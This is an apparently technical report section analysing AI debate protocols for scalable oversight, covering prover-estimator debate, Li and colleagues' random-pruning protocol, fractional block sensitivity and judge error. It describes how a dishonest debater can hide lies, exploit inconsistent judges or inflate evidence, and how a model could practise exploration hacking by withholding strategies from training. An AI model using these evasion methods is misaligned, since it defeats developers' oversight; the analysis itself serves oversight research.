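Only completeness depends on stability. When Alice's answer is wrong, Bob wants estimates that she can't exploit, and the correction procedure produces them whether or not her argument is stable. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol returns no answer where stability fails, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

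The example also shows how accurate the judge must be. By the time the judge decides, Bob's estimate may be 95% for a claim that is true. If Alice says "too low", she gains 0.05 when the judge is right and loses 0.95 when the judge is wrong, so her expected gain is zero if the judge errs 5% of the time. With five divisions instead of two, Bob's final error could be as small as 0.08 percentage points, and the judge's error rate would have to be even smaller. A majority vote over repeated judgments can achieve this if the judge errs independently each time.

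Persistent errors are different because the theorem treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. If the judge always gets a certain claim wrong, the "correct" conclusion is whatever follows from that mistake. The commenter Charlie Steiner suggested that Alice could also exploit inconsistent judges. If people rate cheerful statements as likely and gloomy ones as unlikely, she can word her subclaims to produce contradictory verdicts. Bob then loses either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself.

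### The theorem and what it costs

Theorem 6.1 covers questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$. Let $d$ be the number of divisions, $q$ the number of subclaims in each, and $n$ the length of the question.

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that may come up, and that, for all but a fraction $\gamma$, her argument is $\rho$-stable. Then she has an honest strategy that earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any Bob, on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of questions.
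- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's and every $\eta>0$, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward over all questions to at most
$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

With $\rho=4$ and two divisions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions earns at most 0.8/64 plus $\eta$. Lying therefore reduces her reward if $\eta$ is less than 0.2/64.

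Honest Alice needs only enough computing power to answer the subclaims and see which of Bob's estimates is furthest off. This holds even if Bob has unlimited power. Honest Bob needs a circuit whose size grows like

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

and each gate may consult one of Alice's functions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to Alice's effort because they treat $q$ as a small constant. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five, about 800 billion for 12, and about $10^{92}$ for 100. The proof therefore gives no practical way for Bob to handle 100 subclaims at once, even though his estimates in that example were easy to state. The exponential factor comes from having to represent a probability for every combination of answers.

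Since $\eta$ has to be smaller than the honest reward, Bob's circuit grows with depth $d$ at least like $\rho^{2d}$, while the full tree grows like $q^d$. On this bound, a deeper debate takes less work than the full tree only if $\rho^2 < q$. The argument with 12 studies and $\rho=4$ doesn't meet that condition. A better proof might lower the bound. UK AISI lists it as an open problem to remove any of the bound's factors or show that they are necessary.

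The theorem also helps little with long chains of deduction. If each division halves a chain of 1,024 steps, both resulting subclaims must be true, so $\rho=2$. After ten divisions, the honest reward is $1/2^{11}$, or 1/2,048, and a useful training signal requires on the order of 1,024 debates, one for each step. More stable arguments can require far fewer debates. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, the signal requires on the order of 64 debates, compared with a million if Bob chooses blindly among 100 subclaims at each level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims supported by uncertain evidence.

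### Averages, leaders and followers

Soundness holds only on average, so the outcome of a single debate is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct. Alice may win with a wrong answer or lose with a correct one by chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that this kind of analysis has to be average-case, but they have not proved it. Li and colleagues' protocol gives a guarantee on each question for the same kinds of problems.

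The second limitation is the order in which the debaters choose their strategies. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, the follower sees it and picks the best reply, and the leader's strategy is the one that does best given that reply. Alice has to be the leader because the proof builds Bob's estimates from her strategy, so hers must be fixed first. An honest Alice can safely commit because her strategy works against every Bob, but the theorem does not provide a Bob who could safely commit first against every Alice.

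A second theorem describes what happens at equilibrium, with $\varepsilon$ now an error rate over questions. Suppose Alice can answer the subclaims on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, and her arguments are stable on all but the same fraction. Then, in every approximate equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers correctly with probability greater than $1-5\varepsilon$, provided the approximation is within $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. For $\rho=4$, two divisions and $\varepsilon=1\%$, she is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition may fail on at most one question in 6,400.

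In training, developers can approximate this order by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns by debating a Bob who has nearly found his best reply. They can then judge success by her average reward. If Bob is well trained and this average is close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$, she must be right on most questions. Bob's training matters because Alice can also earn a high reward by lying to a weak opponent.

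### What training could rest on such a guarantee

An average guarantee still allows some wrong answers and does not limit which ones. If Alice is right on 95% of 10,000 research questions, 500 answers are wrong, and they could be the 500 that matter most. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore uses debate only where no small group of mistakes can do serious harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs makes four claims:

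1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
2. Near equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that fraction from growing too large.
4. In this setting, mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The setting is an AI company that uses an agent for research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy of the agent answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre, which limits how many harmful actions the agent can coordinate.

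Suppose each decision can cause a loss of at most $L$ and the system makes $k$ decisions before retraining. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over $T$ decisions, relative to an aligned system, grows no faster than $Lk\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per decision therefore falls as $T$ grows. A low average is not enough if a single decision can cause a disaster, so the fourth claim depends on the setting.

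The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying high-reward strategies, so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out, but one of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the debaters had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety argument from the sketch today.

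A small experiment suggests that even reaching equilibrium may be hard. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with a stronger model as judge. They updated the estimator at every step to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and the prover at every fifth step. After up to 100 steps, the estimator's accuracy still fluctuated around 60%. The prover had hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every one a probability near 50%.

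Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say it is not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They also trained the estimator directly for accuracy rather than with the zero-sum reward. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they don't think the result refutes the theory. But the theory doesn't provide a way to train Bob either. The correction procedure in the proof requires the correct answers to all the subclaims, which can take exponential time to compute. UK AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a faster method exists.

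### How much evidence is really independent?

Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praises the formal work but doesn't think it should much change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. A judge can always achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and she doesn't think the protocol solves the original physics examples. She sees two ways forward. Honest debaters may usually be able to find compact, stable arguments, perhaps by using more independent lines of evidence than the people in her experiments did. Or a protocol might recognise when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch contained an error if there were one.

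The first possibility depends on turning fragile arguments into stable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to do this by taking a majority vote over many pieces of evidence for each basic claim. The evidence must be sufficiently independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Suppose Alice supports a false claim about a drug with 12 reports, all based on the same laboratory's faulty measurements. Every report does show an effect, so Bob gains nothing by giving any of them a low probability, and the majority vote accepts the false claim. If developers use voting to make arguments stable, safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

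Alice also has to understand the evidence, because the theorem requires her to know the correct answer to each subclaim. Irving notes that algebra can recode a problem so that many separate values affect the answer, which would make it appear stable, but Alice may be unable to calculate those values.

The completeness proof requires Alice to estimate probabilities precisely enough to know which subclaim to pursue, and UK AISI lists how far this requirement can be relaxed as an open question. Most practical arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, someone may have to interpret a question before gathering evidence, and a wrong interpretation would make all the evidence irrelevant. The theory assumes that everyone, including Bob, already knows the right answer at such steps, which is unrealistic in ordinary language. UK AISI suspects that accidental mistakes at these steps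 do less harm than strategic ones, and would like a proof that avoiding strategic mistakes requires less stability.

UK AISI asks how to tell in practice whether several findings are independent or come from the same source, and which subjects have enough independent evidence for the theorem to apply. The answer may differ between experimental results and abstract arguments. UK AISI also asks whether debate itself could settle disputes about independence, although an honest Alice would then need a stable argument for her claim about independence too.

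## Which arguments can be pruned at random and still be checked?

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. She says that 66 papers support it and 33 don't. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding an error. If he picks ten different papers at random, his chance of finding at least one error is at least 96%.

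Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption. A single wrong answer is then enough to make her conclusion false. If Bob checks one paper at random, he has a 2% chance of finding it. To raise that to 95%, he has to check 48 of the 50 papers, so sampling saves him almost no work.

Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob respond to these two claims differently. If Alice's answers leave a wide margin, he samples. If the margin is too thin, he points this out and she loses at once. Stability here also helps Bob catch a dishonest Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate it only protected an honest one.

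### How well wrong answers can hide

Applying this idea to rules other than majority requires a general measure of the margin. Let $f$ be the rule that combines the answers to the subclaims, and let $z$ be Alice's answers. A set $B$ of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing only her answers to the subclaims in $B$ reverses the conclusion. In the first example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block.

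The fractional block sensitivity of $f$ at $z$ is the largest total weight that one can place on the sensitive blocks without overloading any subclaim:

$$\rho=\max\sum_{B}w_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_B\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

Dividing these weights by $\rho$ gives probabilities that a liar can use to hide lies. Suppose the liar draws block $B$ with probability $w_B/\rho$ and answers wrongly on that block. The conclusion is then always wrong, but each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $1/\rho$, so the lies are hard to find when $\rho$ is high.

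Every linear program of this kind has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. In this case, the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

$$\rho=\min\sum_{i}t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing the blocks and the second as hitting them. Bob can use the second to choose what to check. If he picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, his pick falls in any given sensitive block with probability at least $1/\rho$. The two programs therefore describe a game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker succeeds with probability exactly $1/\rho$ when both sides play optimally.

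For the 66 papers, Bob gives each a weight of 1/17 and ignores the other 33. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.88. The liar can spread weight equally over all sets of 17 papers until each paper carries a weight of 1, which also gives a total of 66/17. Since the two totals agree, neither plan can be improved. (Li and colleagues use exact fractions, two thirds and one sixth, and get 4.)

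| The claim is true if | Alice's answers | Bob's weights | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| most of 99 subclaims are true | 66 true | 1/17 on each of the 66 | 3.88 |
| most of 99 subclaims are true | 50 true | 1 on each of the 50 | 50 |
| all 99 subclaims are true | 99 true | 1 on each of the 99 | 99 |
| all 99 subclaims are true | 98 true, 1 false | 1 on the false one | 1 |

The last two rows both use the AND rule, but $\rho$ differs because it depends on what Alice says. If she says that all 99 subclaims are true, her mistake could be in any of them. If she says that the claim fails because of one false subclaim, Bob only has to check that one.

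The word "fractional" distinguishes $\rho$ from an older measure, block sensitivity, which is the largest number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. For the 66 papers, block sensitivity is 3, because only three separate sets of 17 fit. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2018) explains that $\rho$ is always at least the block sensitivity and at most the number of answers needed to be certain of the conclusion, which is 50 here.

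Counting whole blocks can understate how hard a lie is to catch. In an example simplified from one by Ambainis and colleagues, Alice claims that nobody at a conference of 100 people has met everyone else, and she answers "no" for each of the 4,950 pairs. Her claim is false only if some person has met all 99 others. Any two people's blocks share the pair made up of those two, so the whole-block count is 1. Bob can do no better than check a random pair, which finds a wrong answer with probability 99/4,950, or 1/50. The fractional measure gives the correct figure, $\rho=50$, whereas the whole-block count might suggest that one well-chosen check would expose any lie.

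### One indispensable premise is affordable

Bob can give subclaims different weights. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires support from most of the 99 papers and the premise that the papers all measure the same thing. She says that the premise is true and that 66 papers support the conclusion. Bob gives the premise a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. The weights total 4.88, so he checks the premise about 20% of the time. If he picked uniformly from the 67 subclaims Alice calls true, he would check it only 1.5% of the time.

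Fractional block sensitivity treats indispensable premises differently from the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues. One indispensable premise among 100 subclaims violates the robustness condition, unless that condition allows for changes to fewer than 1% of the answers. Under fractional block sensitivity, the same premise adds only 1 to $\rho$, and random pruning becomes a problem when an argument has many such premises. Li and colleagues show that the robustness condition is a special case of their own in which every subclaim has the same weight.

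### The protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers, a number of levels $d$, and a limit on the sensitivity, also written $\rho$. Alice then answers the question, and each level proceeds as follows:

1. Alice divides the current claim into $q$ subclaims and answers each one. She loses immediately if her answers don't combine to give the answer she is defending.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the smallest possible total exceeds the limit, Alice loses immediately.
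3. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$. It becomes the current claim, and Alice must defend the answer she gave to it.

After $d$ levels, the judge answers the one remaining claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her and loses otherwise.

Bob needs to understand only how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers, not whether any of them is correct, so he needs no knowledge of the subject. He can prove an objection in step 2 by giving block weights $w_B$ that add up to more than the limit, which anyone can check. For a majority rule, he only has to count her answers. An arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims would be much harder, because there are about $6\times10^{29}$ sets of subclaims to consider. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple.

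They also assume that the division is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims would produce the correct answer to the claim. If Alice had chosen 99 papers from journals that favour her assumption, she could answer every question about them truthfully and still reach a false conclusion, and sampling would never expose the error. Under the protocol, a debater therefore loses for proposing a division that the agreed rule does not accept. People must be able to verify easily that the rule accepts only valid divisions. The rule may reject some valid ones that are too hard to verify.

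### Why the protocol is complete and sound

Completeness requires three things. An honest Alice must be able to divide the claim, and then each subclaim, down to questions for the judge. She must know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up. Those answers must keep the sensitivity within the limit at every step. Alice then wins every debate, whichever subclaims Bob picks, because her answers always combine properly, Bob's objection always fails, and the judge agrees with her at the end.

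The soundness proof follows a wrong answer down the tree. Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer to the current claim.

1. Let $B$ be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. It can't be empty, because correct answers would have combined to give the correct conclusion.
2. Reversing her answers to everything in $B$ would make them all correct, which would reverse the conclusion. So $B$ is a sensitive block.
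3. Bob's weights on $B$ add up to at least 1, and his weights on all the subclaims add up to at most $\rho$. He therefore picks something in $B$ with probability at least $1/\rho$.
4. If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, one level further down.

This bound holds whatever Alice has said before, so she gains nothing by adapting her lies to Bob's earlier choices. Over $d$ levels,

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}]\ \ge\ \rho^{-d}.$$

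If each claim has 99 subclaims, three levels give $99^3=970{,}299$ final claims. With a limit of $\rho=4$, a wrong opening answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/64. A developer needs about 191 debates to catch it with 95% probability, since $(63/64)^{191}$ is just under 5%.

| Levels | Final claims in the tree | Minimum chance of catching a wrong answer | Debates for 95% detection |
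|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1/16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1/64 | 191 |
| 4 | 96 million | 1/256 | 766 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |

The judge answers one question per debate, so 191 debates require 191 judgments instead of 970,299. The debaters save less. Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels, or 297 per debate and about 57,000 over 191 debates. The whole tree contains about 980,000 subclaims, so she gives roughly a seventeenth as many answers as she would for the full tree.

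The number of debates grows like $\rho^d$, so if $\rho<q$, pruning saves work once $d$ is large enough. The argument from 12 drug studies, with $\rho=4$, meets this condition, although it did not meet the condition for prover-estimator debate, $\rho^2<q$.

### Choosing the limit

A developer chooses the limit before the debate, and a low limit saves debates by demanding stronger evidence. With 99 papers at each of three levels, the choice works out as follows:

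| Limit on $\rho$ | Papers that must support Alice | Minimum chance of catching a wrong answer | Debates for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 1/8 | 23 |
| 4 | 66 | 1/64 | 191 |
| 10 | 55 | 1/1,000 | 2,995 |
| 50 | 50 | 1/125,000 | about 374,000 |

The completeness theorem doesn't help a true claim with too little support. Suppose the limit is 4 and 60 of the 99 papers really support Alice's claim. Her honest count gives $\rho=60/11$, or about 5.5, so she loses at once. She needs only one other argument that stays within the limit, which might use a larger body of evidence or divide the claim differently.

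If she can't find one, the rules give her a reason to exaggerate. By saying that 66 papers support her, she passes Bob's test with six false answers. Bob picks one of the six with probability 1/11, and she can then hide the lie again at the next two levels. If each of those levels also has 66 supporting answers, she may lose only 0.6% of debates. She would lose at least 2.7% if she defended the false conclusion with an invented count of 66 against 33, and all of them if she gave an honest count.

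Requiring Alice to win all 191 debates would catch the false conclusion about 99.5% of the time and the exaggeration about two-thirds of the time. The repetitions still protect the developer against most wrong answers. But training that rewarded Alice for single debates would teach her to inflate her evidence on questions like this one. Developers would need to recognise such questions or let her decline to answer them.

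### What makes honesty a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if no alternative does better, whatever the opponent does. When Alice's answer is correct and she has an argument within the limit, she wins every debate by being honest, so she can't improve on it. When her answer is wrong, Bob's sampling works against any strategy she uses. Li and colleagues therefore describe honest play as dominant for both debaters.

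For Bob, random sampling is as good as any other strategy only when debates are repeated. In a single debate, if he happened to know where a false subclaim was, he would do better to pick it than to draw at random. Over enough debates, sampling wins almost every time, so he gains nothing from a cleverer choice.

Unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to keep adjusting to Alice's strategy. He reacts only to the rule and the answers she has just given, so a developer can fix his strategy in advance instead of training it. For a simple rule, an ordinary program could play Bob, and it would not hold back a good objection or learn to cooperate with Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable, but they base this on theory, not an experiment.

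The guarantee also applies to each question separately, so every wrong answer has the same minimum chance of losing, but that chance can be small. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, a wrong answer may still win 63 of 64 debates, so the advantage of honesty on each question can be as small as 1.6 percentage points per debate.

### Why no protocol can do much better on the same tree

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker that sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice without limit, and can look up the judge's answers to at most $m$ final questions. Seeing the whole tree only makes the checker's task easier, so the bound also applies to the real protocol.

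Consider a three-level tree in which every claim splits its 99 subclaims 66 to 33, and suppose that the opening claim is true. Now change some of the judge's answers:

1. Choose 17 of the 66 subclaims that support the opening claim, at random.
2. Under each of those, choose 17 of its 66 supporting subclaims.
3. Do the same once more, and reverse the judge's answers to the final claims chosen.

This changes $17^3=4{,}913$ final answers, about half a percent of the total, and makes the opening claim false. Any given final answer changes with probability at most $(17/66)^3$, or 1 in 58.5, so a checker that asks $m$ questions sees a changed answer with probability at most $m/58.5$. If it sees none, it has seen the same answers as if nothing had changed, so it returns the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one.

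The general theorem says that if the sensitivity is at least $\rho$ at every division, then for any checker there is such a change that reverses the truth of the opening claim but alters the checker's chance of accepting it by at most $m\rho^{-d}$. A checker that errs at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time in both cases needs

$$m\ \ge\ (1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{d}.$$

In the example, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 53 questions. Bob's sampling needs 174 debates using the exact value of 3.88, or 191 if that value is rounded up to 4. A better protocol might close this roughly threefold gap, but the number of questions it needs would still grow like $\rho^d$. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each particular tree, not just the worst one.

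The bound is consistent with cross-examination, which settles a dispute with a single question to the judge. Bob has to know which step is wrong before he asks that question, and the theorem counts whatever he looks up to find out. If he already knew all the judge's answers, he could go straight to the lie, as he does in the prime-counting debate. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get past their bound by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

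The proof also needs the final questions to be different. If Alice's claim required 99 subclaims to be true, but all 99 depended on the same question for the judge, the formula would give $\rho=99$ even though one question would settle them all. When branches share only some of their questions, the true number could lie anywhere in between.

The most important premise is that the judge is a black box, so any pattern of answers is possible and one answer reveals nothing about another. Chen and colleagues drop this premise. They study a source whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula that can't be altered at a few points without changing almost everywhere. A database can be extended into such a polynomial. For such a source, they give a protocol in which the checker asks only one question, however sensitive the computation is. The protocol needs no second debater and is secure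 against a dishonest system with realistic computing power.

Human judgement is unlikely to have this structure. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods could work on people, because the methods would in effect require reading the code that produces a person's judgements. A weaker assumption might still help. For example, if people who reject one paper's method also reject other papers that use it, one answer would be evidence about many others. Nobody has yet turned such a pattern into a protocol with a better guarantee.

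### Arguments that depend on every step

Random pruning doesn't help with long chains of deduction, however Alice groups the steps, and the same is true in prover-estimator debate. A proof with 970,299 steps has $\rho=970{,}299$ if Alice presents it in a single level. If she arranges the steps in three levels of 99, each level has $\rho=99$, and the product is again $99^3=970{,}299$. Either way, Bob finds a single bad step about once in a million debates. He would need 2.9 million debates for a 95% chance of finding it, which is three times as many questions as checking every step once.

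An argument can include short stretches of strict reasoning and still be checked. The soundness proof multiplies the sensitivities of the levels, so they can differ. Suppose Alice's conclusion rests on 66 of 99 papers, and each paper's result rests on ten steps that must all be correct. The product is $3.88\times10$, or about 39, so roughly 115 debates would catch a wrong answer with 95% probability. If the limit were 4 at every level, this argument would fail at the second, where the sensitivity is 10, so the developer would have to set a separate limit for each level.

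Obfuscated arguments remain possible within these limits. Both steps of Alice's two-step recipe must be true, so $\rho=2$, and the division satisfies a limit of 4. After ten levels, Bob reaches the false step in about one of every 1,024 debates. He doesn't need to know where that step is, but the debate has to be repeated many times.

Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural. If each step of an argument relies on a fuzzy human judgement, they think we should distrust a conclusion that any one of those judgements could overturn. This is persuasive for a literature review, but less so for a claim that a program has no security hole or that a contract has no loophole, because such a claim may be true and important and still depend on every line. A proof checker can verify the steps of a mathematical proof, but people have to judge whether a clause is fair or a function does what its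 users want. For a single AI system with no opponent, Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box. The reason is similar, since the checker has to verify every answer from the black box if the output depends on all of them.

All these guarantees assume that the judge is exact. Li and colleagues define the correct answer to a final claim as whatever the judge says about it, so the judge cannot be wrong. That is why one defeat in 191 debates is enough to rule against Alice.

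## How deep should a pruned debate go when the judge makes mistakes?

Li and colleagues' theorems assume an exact judge, but other published work covers parts of the problem. Under Chen and colleagues' robustness condition, the judge can err on a small share of questions. However, their protocols fix the whole computation in advance, whereas Alice builds her argument as the debate proceeds. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* lets Bob override some of the judge's answers, but doesn't specify how deep a debate should go or how often to repeat it.

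None of these works specifies when a randomly sampled debate should stop if the judge makes persistent errors. The calculation below is this report's own extension of the soundness proof by Li and colleagues, not a published theorem.

### The depth condition

In the sampling protocol, Bob follows a lie down to the next level with probability at least $1/\rho$. The judge decides the claim reached after $m$ levels. The sampling weight of a final claim is the probability that Bob's random choices lead to it. If Alice names 66 supporting papers out of 99 and the debate has one level, each of the 66 has a weight of 1/66. The other 33 have a weight of 0, so it doesn't matter if the judge is wrong about them.

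The main assumption is that the final claims the judge gets wrong have a total weight of at most $\eta_m$, whatever decomposition Alice finds. Two bounds follow:

- An honest Alice with a correct answer and a sufficiently stable argument loses only if Bob reaches a misjudged claim. She therefore loses at most a fraction $\eta_m$ of debates.
- A dishonest Alice breaks a rule or ends up defending a false final claim with probability at least $\rho^{-m}$. The judge's mistakes can save her in at most a fraction $\eta_m$ of debates, so she loses at least $\rho^{-m}-\eta_m$.

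Repeated debates can tell the two apart if the second number is larger than the first:

$$\rho^{-m} > 2\eta_m.$$

This condition limits the depth even if the judge is very accurate. Suppose the judge's error rate stops falling at 0.5%, perhaps because people misread a question that often. With $\rho=4$, three levels satisfy the condition, since 1/64 is more than 1%, but four levels do not. A chain of 1,024 steps that Alice halves ten times has $\rho=2$ at each level, so the error rate would have to be below 1 in 2,048.

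The factor of 2 allows for the worst case whether Alice is honest or dishonest. An honest Alice needs only one decomposition that mostly avoids the judge's mistakes, while a dishonest Alice looks for one that triggers them. If an honest Alice could avoid them completely, $\rho^{-m}>\eta_m$ would be enough, but to do that she would have to know where the judge is wrong.

### When another level helps

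The condition can also be written as $\eta_m\rho^m<1/2$. Adding a level multiplies $\rho^m$ by $\rho$, so the left side gets smaller only if

$$\eta_{m+1} < \frac{\eta_m}{\rho}.$$

Adding a level is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the judge's error by more than a factor of $\rho$. Even then it may not be, because losses become rarer and the developer may need more debates to count them.

Here is an example with $\rho=4$, in which the judge gets more accurate at every level:

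| Levels | Judge's error $\eta_m$ | $2\eta_m$ | $\rho^{-m}$ | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 25% | no |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 6.25% | yes |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 1.56% | no |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.39% | no |

A pruned debate should go only two levels deep. The second level cuts the judge's error by a factor of 7.5, but the third and fourth each only halve it. After four levels, the error is one-thirtieth of what it was after one, yet a dishonest Alice might win every debate, while an honest Alice loses one in 200.

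Requiring stronger evidence allows deeper debates. If 98 of the 99 papers at each step must support Alice, $\rho$ falls to 2 and all four depths meet the condition with the same errors. However, few true claims have that much support.

Pearl found a similar requirement for game-playing programs. In one class of games, a program's error has to fall by more than half with each extra move. The equilibrium theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also has a tolerance that shrinks exponentially with depth, $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, but it limits Alice's failures rather than the judge's.

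More searching can make a program choose worse moves even if it recognises every winning position. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) proved this in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* for programs that rate a move by averaging the results of many randomly sampled continuations. Their proof covers the harshest of their artificial games, where a player who can win has only one winning move out of $b$, and it requires the program to spread its samples widely enough. The choices get worse because good and bad moves come to have nearly the same share of winning positions below them. In their model, the difference shrinks by a factor of $b$ with each move, just as a liar's minimum chance of losing shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ with each level.

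Their measurements of real chess games suggest that one depth may not suit every branch. In about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning. Later in the game, most positions were either very forgiving or very unforgiving. If arguments are this uneven, a debate could safely continue through a step with $\rho$ close to 1, but should stop before a step with $\rho=10$ unless the next claims are more than ten times as easy to judge.

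### Counting losses instead of convicting on one

With an exact judge, one loss proves that Alice's answer is wrong, and 47 two-level debates catch a liar 95% of the time. If the judge has a 2% error, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 47 up to 61% of the time. A liar can lose as few as 4.25% of debates, so catching one with 95% probability takes 69 debates. An honest Alice could lose at least one of those 75% of the time. To keep the risk of wrongly rejecting an honest Alice's answer below 5%, a developer could run at most two debates, which might catch a liar only 8% of the time.

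A better test sets a threshold for the number of losses. In 620 debates, an honest Alice loses at most about 12 on average, and a liar loses at least 26 on average. If the developer rejects her answer when she loses 19 or more, the chance of rejecting an honest answer and the chance of accepting a lie are each at most about 5%. The test still works if Alice changes her strategy between debates, because Bob draws new branches each time and the bounds apply to every debate.

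In this example, a liar can win a single debate 95.75% of the time. That is far less soundness than Brown-Cohen and colleagues required in 2023, but the test as a whole meets their requirement.

The cost rises steeply as the error approaches the limit, which is 3.125% for two levels:

| Judge's error | Honest Alice loses at most | Liar loses at least | Debates for about 5% error each way |
|---|---|---|---|
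| 0 | 0 | 6.25% | 47 |
| 1% | 1% | 5.25% | 170 |
| 2% | 2% | 4.25% | 620 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 2,100 |
| 3% | 3% | 3.25% | 52,000 |

With an exact judge, an honest Alice is never convicted. A two-level tree with 99 subclaims per step has only 9,801 final claims. At a judge error of 3%, having the judge decide all of them would take less work than running the debate.

With stronger evidence, the developer also needs fewer debates. With $\rho=2$, two levels and an error of 2%, a liar loses at least 23% of debates, so the developer needs only 26 debates and can reject Alice's answer after three losses.

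The threshold test protects the developer's verdict, but training on single debates would still reward Alice for agreeing with the judge's mistakes. Suppose 70 of 99 papers support her claim in a one-level debate, and the judge wrongly rejects two of the 70. If she reports all 70, she loses whenever Bob picks one of those two, which is 2.9% of the time. If she reports only 68, her argument is still within the limit of $\rho=4$ and she never loses. Her conclusion is correct either way, but she has learned to give false answers about two papers. Honesty, which was a dominant strategy with an exact judge, therefore no longer is.

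### Why fresh errors are different

The depth condition assumes persistent errors, which the judge repeats when asked the same question again. Holland, Zhu and Xue's *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) instead assumes fresh errors, which are independent each time the judge answers. If errors are fresh and the judge does better than chance on the opening claim, the developer can skip the debate, ask the judge about that claim repeatedly and take the majority answer. A judge who is right 60% of the time needs to give about 65 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

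Debate is still useful if the judge is barely better than chance. If the judge is right 51% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over about 6,800 answers is right about 95% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, adding more answers makes the majority less reliable, so the debate has to continue until it reaches claims that the judge finds easier.

Once it does, fresh errors take little work to remove. In the two-level example, if the 2% error is fresh and the judge answers each final question five times, the majority answer is wrong less than once in 10,000 questions. The developer can go back to 47 debates and convict Alice if she loses even one, with a 0.4% chance of convicting her if she is honest. That takes 235 answers from the judge, compared with 620 if the errors are persistent.

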